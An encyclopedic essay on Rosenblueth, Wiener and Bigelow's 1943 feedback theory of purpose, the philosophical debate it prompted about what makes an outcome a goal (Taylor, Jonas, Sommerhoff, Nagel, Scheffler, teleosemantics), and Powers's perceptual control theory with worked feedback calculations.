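# The legacy of Arturo Rosenblueth's feedback account of goal-directedness

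## Purpose as error-correcting feedback: the papers of 1943 and 1950

The feedback account of goal-directedness is a theory of what it takes for a thing to act for a purpose. The Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set it out in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition. It is teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the gap between the system's present state and a target state drives a correction that reduces the gap. A torpedo that homes on a ship and a person who lifts a glass of water both qualify.

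Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a bad reputation in science at the time, mainly because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. The three authors wanted to keep the concept of purpose without that implication. Their paper became a founding text of cybernetics, Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Rosenblueth and Wiener defended it in 1950 against the philosopher Richard Taylor, and much of the later argument over goals starts from points Taylor raised.

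### Harvard physiology and anti-aircraft fire

Rosenblueth worked at Harvard Medical School with Walter Cannon, the physiologist known for his research on homeostasis, the body's regulation of its own internal conditions. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, recalled first meeting Rosenblueth at the monthly dinners where Rosenblueth led discussions of scientific method. Both believed that the neglected areas between established sciences were the best place to work. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, doubts that the feedback account is Cannon's homeostasis applied to behaviour, because homeostasis keeps an organism alive, while the cyberneticians put little weight on self-maintenance, and because Rosenblueth's own later chapter on homeostasis does not mention purpose.

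The other half came from the war. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to volunteer his services (Najafi and Galison, 2003, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Aircraft had become so fast that a gunner had to aim at the place where the plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener and Bigelow tried to predict that place from the plane's past track. The simplest method was to extend the track in a straight line, which had some logic because a plane that weaves spends longer in danger. But once the first shell had burst, the pilot would probably dodge. His options were limited, because too sharp a turn would make him black out or break up the plane, and a man under fire tends to fall back on his training.

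The engineers needed a mathematical description of the two people involved, the pilot and the gunner. According to Galison (2001) in *Pragmatism at War*, Wiener came to treat the pilot, and then the gunner, as a self-correcting device. The predictor was not a success, as Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but the work on it left Wiener thinking about purpose in terms of negative feedback.

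*The Engineering of Purpose* traces feedback from a water clock of the third century BC to the governor that James Watt devised for steam engines in 1788. As the engine speeds up, the governor's two spinning weights fly apart and reduce the flow of steam. Wiener and Bigelow suspected that voluntary movement also depends on feedback. Wiener argued that a person who picks up a pencil wills the result rather than the movement of particular muscles, so the nervous system must receive continuous information about how far the hand still has to go. Some patients with syphilis of the nervous system lose this information and cannot perform the act without a substitute such as sight.

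Engineers also knew that overly abrupt feedback makes a ship's rudder overshoot, then overshoot further the other way, until the steering gear breaks down. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness affected voluntary action in the same way. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum. Wiener called this "a most significant confirmation" of the hypothesis, which is strong language for a single clinical resemblance. He described the paper that followed as only a statement of programme for future experiments.

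### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues first define their method, the behaviouristic study of an object. It examines the object's output (any change it produces in its surroundings), its input (any outside event that modifies it) and the relations between the two. It leaves out the object's structure and inner organisation, which belong to what they call functional study. They define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. They admit that this definition is too broad to be useful, so they divide behaviour into narrower classes.

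"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) first divides behaviour into active and passive according to the source of its energy. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy in its output, while in passive behaviour the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws an object or a bird soars.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) divides active behaviour into random and purposeful. Behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. The paper concedes that "may be interpreted" is vague and defends the concept by appeal to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink selects a purpose, and the muscles follow. The paper argues that physiology had so far failed to explain voluntary movement because an experimenter who stimulates the motor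 regions of the brain sets off the output pathways but not a purpose. This is odd support for a behaviouristic concept, since it rests on a person's awareness of his own acts.

The machine examples in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" make the idea clearer. A roulette wheel is purposeless by design. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend toward a final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. The paper calls a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful" and uses the engineers' word "servomechanism" for all such machines. Nahas objects that "intrinsic" has lost its meaning here, because the torpedo gets its goal from the people who build and use it. Hans Jonas and other philosophers pressed the same complaint.

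Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback, by which the authors mean control by the margin of error relative to a goal. Engineers also used the word for any return of output to input. The authors set aside positive feedback, in which the returned signal has the same sign as the original and adds to it, as in some amplifiers. A frog striking at a fly, or a snake striking at a frog, has no control by feedback once the strike has begun, because the movement is so fast that a nerve impulse would probably not have time to travel from the eye to the brain and out to the muscles. The authors put a machine that is set to hit a lamp but cannot sense light in the same class.

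Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's last division of feedback behaviour is between predictive and non-predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to without predicting. They say the same of a bloodhound on a trail, because scent gives it information about distance but not time. A cat running toward the place where a mouse is going to be makes a first-order prediction, because it needs to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, since the thrower must also foresee the path of the stone. Anti-aircraft fire requires at least that, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires a higher order still. They suspect that rats and dogs cannot make third- or fourth-order predictions, and that this may be part of the difference between humans and other mammals.

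The authors acknowledge that other trees are possible. Each division picks out one interesting feature, "leaving an amorphous remainder", and they could equally have sorted behaviour into linear and non-linear. They prefer their own scheme partly because it applies to both machines and organisms. The likeness is limited to behaviour, since a machine and an organism can do similar things by different means. A television receiver of the day scanned an image point by point, some 20 million times a second, while a human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel.

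### Correction and overshoot

A small calculation shows how negative feedback works and how it fails. Suppose a system is some distance from its goal, and at each step it measures the error and makes a correction equal to a fraction k of it. What remains is

next error = (1 − k) × last error.

From a starting value of 10, the error changes over time in very different ways for three values of k. A negative error means that the system is past the goal.

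| k | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 2.5 | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.75 |

The error shrinks toward zero whenever k is between 0 and 2. When k is 1, the error disappears in one step, and when k is 2, it alternates between 10 and −10 forever. When k is 2.5, each correction is in the right direction but overshoots by so much that the error grows. A negative k produces positive feedback in the ordinary sense, in which the error grows without changing sign.

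Most real devices correct themselves continuously, and when their feedback fails, the usual cause is delay. A correction based on an out-of-date error can arrive after the object has passed the goal and push it further away. This is what Rosenblueth and colleagues mean when they write that badly damped feedback turns positive "for certain frequencies of oscillation". They describe a machine built to run into a moving light. As the light moves, the machine overshoots, and the light then acts on it more strongly and turns it back. It overshoots again by more and misses the light.

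The patient with cerebellar disease looks much the same. Nothing obvious is wrong at rest. But when the patient tries to carry a glass of water from a table to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. The authors suggest from this that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

In both cases, the behaviour is a series of widening swings that never reaches the final condition supposed to mark its purpose. Rosenblueth and his co-authors know the goal only because a designer built the machine to hit the light and the patient had agreed to drink.

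### Two tensions, and the trouble with final causes

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is not quite consistent about feedback. It states that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back," but in the same paragraph it defines a class of purposeful behaviour that lacks it. Nahas suggests that the word shifts its meaning: a signal from the goal must start any purposeful act, but only in teleological behaviour do such signals go on steering it. That reading accounts for the snake, which saw the frog before it struck, but not for the machine that cannot sense light, because no signal from the lamp ever reaches it. Since somebody else aimed the machine, it is hard to see how it differs from the gun, whose aim Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had refused to count as the gun's own purpose.

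A deeper difficulty with the method is that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" sets out to ignore internal structure, yet defines teleology by a kind of control, which seems to be a fact about how a thing works inside. Nahas reads the paper as defining feedback, too, purely by inputs and outputs. This reading has some merit, since one can cover or move the lamp and see whether the machine changes course without opening the case. But the paper does not keep to such tests. It concludes that the snake's strike lacks feedback by a physiological argument about how long an impulse takes to get from retina to muscle. Two years later Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote, in a passage that Nahas quotes, that different physical structures can give the same output for the same input. If so, input and output can show that something corrects the error, but not what corrects it. The 1943 paper also leaves open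 where in the torpedo the target state might be. Control theorists later answered that question with a reference value, the internal setting with which a control system compares its sensed input.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) argues that teleology was discredited because people defined it to imply a cause that comes after its effect. When scientists rejected this backward cause, they rejected purpose too. The paper instead treats purposefulness as "quite independent of causality, initial or final". It also argues that the opposite of teleology is non-teleology, not determinism, so a torpedo can be both wholly deterministic and teleological.

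It is less clear how this is supposed to dissolve the problem. *The Engineering of Purpose* gives the reading that most engineers would find natural, in which present causes have present effects, arranged in a circle. The loop above works this way, since each error exists before the correction it produces. But as Nahas points out, the authors claim that all purposeful behaviour is independent of causality, including behaviour without feedback, where there is no circle. Nahas thinks the likeliest reading is that causes belong to functional study and purposes to behaviouristic study, so that the idea of a purpose acting backward confuses the two. The paper's closing sentence supports this, since it contrasts causality, as a "functional relationship", with behaviour. On this reading, however, purpose explains nothing about mechanism, whereas the paper's most concrete scientific result, the suggestion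 about the cerebellum, is a claim about mechanism.

### The exchange with Richard Taylor

Philosophy of Science, which had published the original paper, printed Taylor's criticism and the reply to it in its October 1950 issue, followed by a rejoinder from Taylor. Taylor, who taught at Brown University, took up the essay seven years after it appeared because the rise of cybernetics had given it an importance that nobody could have foreseen in 1943.

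Some of the objections are to wording. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observes that if behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, then a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* uses "correlation" once and never defines it, and in ordinary usage two things are correlated if they stand in any mutual relation. The counterexamples that Nahas reports from Taylor are more damaging. Putting a weight in the roulette wheel gives it a final condition, and if a clock happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, its hands have reached a definite correlation with an event. Taken literally, the definition makes both machines purposeful. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

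Rosenblueth and Wiener replied without Bigelow. They accepted that the wheel counted as purposeful, and Nahas notes that they revised the classification to admit passive purposeful behaviour, with the compass needle and the weighted roulette as examples. This is consistent, but it lets behaviour count as purposeful very easily, and leaves negative feedback as nearly the only thing that distinguishes the torpedo from the compass.

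They conceded nothing on method. Purpose still had to be "recognizable from the nature of the act", whatever the structure of the thing acting. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their best example, in which a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it makes to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether the driver is a human being or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls. Galison quotes Wiener's general statement of the view from the same year, "as objects of scientific enquiry, humans do not differ from machines." The argument was that the methods that work for studying machines are also the only fruitful ones for studying animals and people. This thesis is narrower than it sounds, because one could accept it and still think that the human driver has something the mechanism lacks.

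In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties, and conceded that he had offered no account of purpose of his own. He now gave one, which ties purpose to belief and desire. He also remarked that people need not watch their own behaviour to find out what their goals are, a point that uses the 1943 paper's appeal to voluntary action against it. On his view, the two cars differ in the respect that matters for purpose, unless the mechanism also has beliefs and desires.

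Taylor took belief very broadly, however. He allowed that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if the man had never thought about the chair, and he treated desire in much the same way. An onlooker can infer a belief of that sort from the way the man sits down. This brings Taylor some way back toward the position he was attacking and makes it harder to say why a sufficiently elaborate pursuing mechanism could not have such beliefs too.

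Taylor's rejoinder also noted that the Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a nearly identical thesis more than thirty years earlier, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry's 1917 article came out of a circle of American philosophers and psychologists who wanted to define purpose by behaviour. One of them, Edwin Holt, had imagined a swimming creature with two light-sensitive spots, each connected to the fin on the opposite side, so that it steers itself toward a light. Wiener studied at Harvard while Perry and Holt taught there, and later corresponded with Perry, but he complained in a 1942 letter that "no behaviorist has ever really understood the possibilities of behavior". The 1943 paper has no references, and Nahas, who has looked for a line of influence, calls the evidence limited and circumstantial.

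Perry only partly accepted the thesis he reviewed. He agreed that a thermostat and an organism can both respond to changing conditions in ways that produce a constant result, and that it might be useful to call this purpose. But he saw no sense in saying that the response occurs *in order to* produce the result. He thought one could say this only where there is learning, which the 1943 definition does not require. In his view, an animal that tries one thing after another and keeps what works has a standing drive that determines what counts as success, and only then can one speak of means and ends.

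## Philosophers on what makes an outcome a goal

Perry had objected that a result can be constant without anything happening for its sake. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas raised a similar objection against the cyberneticians in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). He thought the 1943 definition confused two meanings of "end": the point where a process stops and what the process is for. If a goal is only the condition in which behaviour ends, then death is the goal of life, since every organism's behaviour ends there. Every other process would be purposeful too, since it also stops somewhere. This is the triviality objection, that a loose definition lets every behaviour count as goal-directed.

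The 1943 paper's requirements of active behaviour and a definite correlation with another object do little to exclude such cases. Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped the first requirement in 1950, and Taylor had shown with his example of a broken clock how easy it is to meet the second.

Jonas also compared the homing torpedo with one steered by a human pilot. An observer on the target ship would see the same course and corrections in both cases. The pilot's eyes and hands do what the mechanism does, but his reasons for being there, such as loyalty or fear of his officers, are not part of the steering and explain why he corrects the error at all. Jonas concluded that the pilot has a purpose of his own, whereas a mechanism in his place would only serve the navy's. In his view, an animal has purposes because it must keep feeding itself to exist, whereas a machine exists whether it is running or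 idle.

The argument shows that a description of the steering leaves out something important about the pilot, but it is less clear that the missing thing is the goal. We can ask what a torpedo is aimed at without asking whether it cares about hitting the target, and a definition that covered only the first question would still be useful.

### Goals as patterns of behaviour

Several biologists and philosophers looked for such a definition in the 1940s and 1950s. They relied on two properties, plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, illustrates with a hunting falcon. Plasticity means reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. The falcon makes its way to the prey wherever in the field it starts. Persistence means compensating for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome, as the falcon does when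 the prey runs or a tree is in the way. An experimenter can test for both properties without knowing what goes on inside the bird.

Gerd Sommerhoff gave the idea a formal definition in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He regarded purposiveness, in the summary of *A Sharper Image* (2020), as an abstract but objective property that an observer can discover by watching a system over time, with no assumptions about hidden mental states. He called the property directive correlation. It relates four things at three times:

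- C, an earlier circumstance at time t₀, which Sommerhoff called the coenetic (roughly, "shared") variable
- E, the state of the environment at a later time t₁
- R, the system's response, also at t₁
- G, the outcome at t₂

The response R is directively correlated with E, with respect to G, if there is a range of possible values of C that meets two conditions. First, any change of C within the range would change both E and R. Second, every resulting pair of E and R would lead to G, while mismatched pairs would not.

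A gun tracks an aircraft crossing in front of it, and its shell takes four seconds to arrive. C is the aircraft's speed just before firing, E is its speed at firing, and R is how far ahead of it the gun points. The shell hits only if R = 4 × E, so the gun must point 400 metres ahead of an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second, and 600 metres ahead at 150 metres per second. If the gun would have aimed correctly at either speed, its aim is directively correlated with the aircraft's motion with respect to a hit. A gun fixed at 400 metres would hit the slower aircraft only by luck, because it would miss the faster one by 200 metres.

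The second condition rules out Jonas's example of death. An organism eventually dies whether or not its responses match its surroundings, so mismatched pairs lead to death as well. Taylor's clock fails too, because nothing adjusts the time of its breakdown to the calendar.

Sommerhoff's definition does not mention feedback. The gun satisfies it despite receiving no information once the shell has left, and a snake's strike could too. Negative feedback is one way to keep response and environment matched, and prediction is another. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and leading cybernetician, reworked the definition in set theory in his private journal in 1958 and 1959, under the index heading *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*. The definition also depends on what would have happened for other values of C. An observer can sample those possibilities through repeated trials but never sees all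 of them at once.

### The ball in the bowl

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, focused on the parts of a system rather than the match between the system and its surroundings. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he described a system in a state G, with parts that can each vary. He defined a "primary variation" as a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is "directively organized" towards G if the other parts then change so as to keep it in G or bring it back. The wider the range of primary variations it can compensate for, the more directively organized it is.

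Body temperature fits Nagel's account well. Let G be a body temperature of about 37°C, and let the parts include the skin's blood vessels, the sweat glands and the muscles. If the vessels widen on a cold day, the body loses heat and will leave G unless something else changes. The muscles then shiver, which produces heat and keeps the temperature close to 37°C. Nagel deliberately avoided words such as "goal" and "purpose" in his description. He thought that explanations by goals and explanations by mechanisms differ mainly in emphasis. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) describes Nagel's position as essentially the cybernetic view of Rosenblueth and colleagues and of Sommerhoff.

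A ball at the bottom of a bowl is a problem for all such definitions. It rolls back to the bottom from many starting points and after many disturbances, so it is both plastic and persistent. Nagel did not want to call it goal-directed, so he added a condition, with roots in Sommerhoff's work, that the variables of the system must be independent of one another. At any given moment, each must be able to have any value, within limits, whatever the values of the others. The ball fails this condition because, by the laws of motion, its position in the bowl determines the force that pulls it back. The regulation of body temperature meets it because only the organisation of the body, and no law of physics, connects the width of a blood vessel in the skin with the rate at which a muscle shivers.

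It is hard to say exactly which variables have to be independent. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), considers several answers and finds a counterexample to each. If any two independent variables will do, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its swing depends on both gravity and the local temperature, which changes the band's length. Requiring two independent restoring forces still admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring those forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but it also excludes one of Nagel's own favourite examples, the regulation of water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water and not to each other.

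Another option is to require that the disturbing forces be independent of the restoring ones. But in a healthy body they are not independent, because regulation consists in balancing a disturbance with a response. Nagel's revision in the 1970s therefore made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was Watt's governor. When it is disconnected from the steam engine, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the governor's arms. Bedau replies that smashing the bowl would likewise end the balance between the forces on the marble.

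Bedau's reply does not address an obvious difference between the governor and the marble. Part of the governor registers the engine's speed and acts on the steam supply, while nothing in the bowl registers where the marble is. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), notes that requiring negative feedback would exclude both the ball and the pendulum. This requirement would vindicate part of the 1943 paper, though it would conflict somewhat with the paper's behaviouristic method.

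Tugby is also open to accepting the ball as goal-directed to a very small degree, and suspects that Rosenblueth and Wiener would have been too, given what they said about the compass needle. Nagel argued that a concept which applies to "well nigh all processes" is superfluous. Bedau adds that a malfunctioning system would then be directed at whatever state its malfunction keeps it in. For instance, a thermostat with a faulty sensor may persistently hold a room at 28°C. Bedau concludes that the trouble comes from trying to define goals without reference to value, which brings him fairly close to Jonas.

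### The cat at the empty mousehole

Every definition so far relies on cases in which the system reaches its goal. The problem of failure is the difficulty of saying what a system's goal is when the system never reaches it. The machine of 1943 that swings past the light and never recovers was already an example, and Taylor raised the problem in 1950. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler gave it its best-known form in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963), mainly in answer to Richard Braithwaite, a British philosopher who had defined goal-directed behaviour by its plasticity.

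A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and no mouse comes out. Presumably the cat is trying to catch a mouse. But no chain of events leads from the crouching to a mouse, so there is no pattern of success to point to, and the same crouch is compatible with an interest in a bird. Feedback makes things worse if the error signal has to come from the target, because a mouse that does not exist sends no signals. The usual answer is that the cat intends to catch a mouse. Nagel and Braithwaite could not use it, since they wanted to explain goals without relying on intentions. (A version of the puzzle returns in measures for AI, where *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses whether a mouse in a maze has the cheese as its goal.)

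The natural repair is to say that even if the hole is empty, the cat's goal is a mouse because the cat would have chased one if it had appeared. But Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, so by the same reasoning cream was the goal of the crouching. The cat might have had to change its goal to go after the cream, but this reply assumes that we already know what the goal was.

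Tugby compares this debate with a later one over dispositions, such as fragility or solubility, and finds the same counterexamples in both. In some of them, the conditional is false although the goal is real. Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would put down some salmon the moment one appeared. The cat would then ignore the mouse. In a variant of another of Scheffler's examples, a dog paws at the door of a cave to get out, but if the door opened, the dog would feel the freezing air and stay inside.

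The philosopher David Lewis revised the analysis of dispositions to consider only what would happen if the relevant internal properties stayed the same, and his revision might be adapted here. It handles the examples of the salmon and the cold air, in which what the animal wants changes, but it doesn't handle interference from outside. Tugby borrows the philosopher Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that always wounds its victims and never kills them, and supposes that misleading shadows spoil its aim. Nothing inside the bird changes, yet everything it does or would do in that place suggests that its goal is to wound rather than to kill.

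Adding "if nothing gets in the way" does not help unless one can say what counts as getting in the way. A complete list of obstacles would be endless. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the condition becomes "the outcome would occur unless something prevented it", which is true of any outcome.

Tugby concludes that the cat's goal explains what it would do, rather than the reverse, and that goal-directedness is a real and irreducible property, a power. A system can be directed at an outcome it never reaches, just as salt has the power to dissolve even if it never touches water. On this proposal, a power is goal-directed when it belongs to a complex system and is plastic and persistent in how it would operate.

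Tugby admits that impossible goals are still a problem for this view, because it is unclear how anything could have a power to do the impossible. A further difficulty is that the cat crouching at the mousehole has both the power to catch mice and the power to get at cream. Tugby distinguishes latent powers from active ones, and would presumably say that only the power to catch mice is active then. But calling that power irreducible does not explain what makes the crouching an exercise of it rather than of the other.

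### History as the answer

Other philosophers looked to the past for that fact. Larry Wright argued in *Functions* (1973) that the function of a thing is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but we have hearts because they pump. Wright similarly argued that behaviour is for the sake of an outcome if it tends to bring the outcome about and occurs *because* it tends to do so. This gives a sense to the "in order to" that Perry could not find in the thermostat. On this account, reaching the bottom of a bowl is not a ball's goal, because the past results of rolling there do not explain why the ball does so.

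A behavior's function can still differ from its goal. Okasha discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light show that they are keeping the brightness around them roughly constant, so Wright took this to be the goal. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators. On either account, the function differs from the goal, because the plankton respond to light but benefit from something that varies with it.

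The biologist Ernst Mayr, who took part in the same debate as Wright, Nagel and Sommerhoff, argued explicitly against the feedback account. He held that a process is goal-directed because an evolved programme, mainly a genetic one, guides it to its endpoint, and that negative feedback only makes the process more precise. Nagel objected that nobody inspects the programme before judging that an animal is pursuing something. Okasha answers that this objection confuses how we *tell* that something has a goal with what *makes* it have one. The same answer applies to Rosenblueth and Wiener, who insisted in 1950 that purpose must be recognisable from the act.

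In the 1980s, the American philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed the historical approach into a family of theories called teleosemantics. On these theories, what an internal state represents depends on its function, which is usually fixed by a history of selection or learning. Millikan and Dretske mainly wanted to explain how a brain state can be about something and be wrong about it. They were not primarily responding to the cyberneticians, although Dretske uses a thermostat as one of his examples.

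The standard case is a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing. In a pond most such things are flies, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at lead pellets. If we go by what triggers the snap, or by what the frog would do in other circumstances, its target is anything small, dark and moving, and it never makes a mistake. On Millikan's view, we have to ask why frogs have this mechanism. Earlier frogs that snapped in this way left descendants because they swallowed food often enough. The snapping is therefore for getting food, and each pellet the frog swallows is an error, even if it never catches another fly. The history of selection sets a standard that present behaviour can fail to meet. The same account applies to the cat at the mousehole. If cats wait at holes because waiting there has caught mice, then the crouching is directed at mice, regardless of how the cat would respond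 to cream.

The standard is not perfectly precise, because the things ancestral frogs swallowed were at once flies, food, and small, dark, moving objects. Philosophers disagree about which of these descriptions captures what the frogs were selected to swallow. If it is small, dark, moving objects, then swallowing the pellet is not a mistake.

Dretske gave the central role to learning within an individual's life. On his account, an internal state comes to control a movement because it reliably indicates some condition and because the movement has brought a reward. In a thermostat, by contrast, the temperature-sensitive strip controls the furnace because an engineer connected them. Perry had made much the same distinction in 1917.

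The most famous objection to all these views involves an exact duplicate. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling a perfect copy of him from other molecules. A copy of the frog made in the same way would follow flies with its eyes, snap at them and eat them. But it would have no ancestors and would have learned nothing, so on a strictly historical theory its snapping would have no goal, and swallowing a pellet would not be an error. Many people find this absurd, since the two frogs differ only in their histories. Millikan accepts the consequence and holds that a theory of what functions actually are does not have to fit every imaginary case. On Dretske's view, the copy could acquire goals as it learned.

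For philosophers in Nagel's tradition, the duplicate is an easy case. They hold that a system is goal-directed because of its current organisation, so the duplicate is goal-directed from the first moment. Rosenblueth and Wiener used a related argument in 1950 against determining a machine's goal by its designer's intentions. A weapon could turn out to hunt people its designer never meant to harm, and it would be strange to deny that those people were its targets.

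Some recent work tries to allow for error without making goals depend on ancestry. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, derive the standard for error from the way an organism maintains itself, including its organised patterns of perception and movement. A duplicate frog would have to maintain itself as soon as it existed, so it could presumably go wrong at once. A torpedo does nothing to maintain itself, so on this view, as on Jonas's, its goal would still belong to somebody else.

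## Where the goal sits in control theory, early AI and second-order cybernetics

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote in 1943 that an object can reach its goal only if "signals from the goal" direct it at some point. For a torpedo chasing a ship, this suggests that the goal is the ship. Elsewhere in the paper they treat the goal as a final state, which can differ between two torpedoes chasing the same ship. Suppose both steer by the noise of the ship's engine. One turns towards the noise until it hits. The other turns away whenever the noise rises above a certain level, so it trails the ship at a distance. Since both receive the same signals from the same ship, the difference in their goals must lie inside the torpedoes.

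Control engineers locate the goal in the reference value, a setting inside the system. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, writes that such a goal is "neither outside the mechanism, nor does it lie in the future". This removes the worry about backward causes more simply than the 1943 paper did, because the setting exists before the behaviour it guides. It also excludes the compass needle, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had accepted as goal-directed in 1950. The needle has no setting of its own, and the surrounding magnetic field determines where it comes to rest. Von Glasersfeld reads an internal reference value into the 1943 paper too, but the paper does not mention one. His better source for the idea is William Powers, an American physicist and engineer.

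### Powers and the control of perception

Powers began to apply control theory to human behaviour in the 1950s and published *Behavior: The Control of Perception* in 1973. In the book, he argued that people and animals act to keep what they sense close to an internal setting, and that they vary their actions as much as that requires.

Two equations describe the simplest loop. Let p be what the system senses, r the reference value, d a disturbance from outside, and G the gain, which is how strongly the system reacts to an error:

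output = G(r − p)

p = output + d

Substituting the first into the second gives

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G).

In a heated room, for example, p is the room's temperature, d is the outdoor temperature, and the output is the number of degrees the heater adds. Here r is 20°C and G is 50.

| Outdoors (d) | Added by the heater | Room (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.61 | 19.61 |
| −10 | 29.41 | 19.41 |

When it gets ten degrees colder outside, the room cools by only 0.2 degrees, because the heater adds another 9.8. If the heater had kept its old output, the room would have fallen to 9.61°C. By contrast, raising the reference value r to 25 takes the room to 24.51°C when it is 0°C outside. The room never quite reaches the reference value, because this type of heater produces nothing when the error is zero, but a higher gain narrows the gap.

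The loop settles at these values. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, also worked out how it gets there. If the heater jumped at every step to the full output given by the first equation, each deviation from the settled value would be 50 times the last and in the opposite direction. The output must therefore move only a fraction K of the way at each step, which multiplies the deviation by 1 − K(1 + G). The same rule governs overshoot in the 1943 machine, with K(1 + G) as the size of the correction. With a gain of 50, the loop settles only if K is below 2/51, or about 0.04.

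The heater senses only the room, yet its output follows the outdoor temperature almost perfectly. Runkel (2003), in *Do it yourself*, describes a demonstration of the same effect with two rubber bands knotted together. Two people each hook a finger through one end, and one of them tries to keep the knot over a dot. Whenever the other person pulls back, the first pulls back by the same distance. She is watching only the knot, but an onlooker could easily conclude that she is copying the other person's hand.

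### Testing for a controlled variable

Powers turned this into a test for what a system is controlling. The investigator guesses at a variable, calculates how much a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed it, and then applies the disturbance. In the heated room, the expected change is 10 degrees and the observed change is 0.2, so something is controlling the temperature. The investigator must then confirm that the system senses the variable, because a system can control only what it senses.

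In one of Powers's experiments, volunteers used a single stick to move four bars on a screen. The stick pushed two bars up whenever it pushed the other two down, and a computer added a separate random disturbance to each bar. Powers asked each volunteer to choose a bar and hold it steady. Because the stick always moved all four bars, the hand movements alone did not reveal the choice. But the chosen bar moved far less than expected from the combined effects of the stick and the disturbance, while the other three wandered. Covering the chosen bar with cardboard ended the volunteer's control of it, but covering the others had no effect. Volunteers could also control something less obvious, such as the difference in height between two bars, while the two bars drifted up and down together.

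The test measures persistence, but it is stricter than the definitions philosophers had proposed because it also checks for sensing. The marble in the bowl fails this check because it has no sensor that one could cover to stop it rolling back. The test also eases the 1943 paper's conflict over internal structure, since an investigator working entirely from outside can get evidence of an internal setting.

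Reference values also help with the problem of failure. The machine that swings past the light keeps its reference value however badly it steers. A cat at an empty mousehole can compare what it senses with an internal setting, so it needs no signal from a mouse. But this does not explain why the setting is for mice rather than cream. The thermostat with the faulty sensor raises the same difficulty. Powers's test would show that it controls the room's temperature at 28°C, although its own signal is at 20. Whether 28 is its goal depends on what the signal represents, and teleosemantics, unlike control theory, offers an answer to that.

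The test is also less decisive outside the laboratory. Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, applies it to a man walking down a street. If he is out for exercise, he should refuse a lift. If he wants a newspaper, he should turn round when he hears that the shop ahead has sold out but a machine behind him still has copies. But a man might refuse a lift for many reasons, so it would take several disturbances to tell which one applies.

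Powers also had to explain where reference values come from. A driver sets the reference speed for a cruise control, but no one can set the driver's own reference values directly. Powers proposed a hierarchy, eventually of eleven levels in humans, in which the output of each control system sets the reference values of those below it. For example, checking share prices requires a newspaper, which requires walking to the shop, which requires certain tensions in the leg muscles. Fever is a well-supported case of a reference value that changes. At the start of an infection the body's reference temperature rises, so a patient who is already warmer than usual feels cold and shivers. McCulloch, in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, credits Cannon with noticing that the value a body seeks can shift with the demands on it. Powers's hierarchy still leaves open where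 the goals of the top level come from, since there is no higher system to set them.

### Powers's complaints about psychology

By 1978, Powers thought that psychology had wasted the thirty years since Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Many psychologists dismissed control theory as a loose analogy between people and machines. Powers replied that the machines were modeled on people, since the engineers of the 1930s had to study how people controlled things before they could build devices to take over the job.

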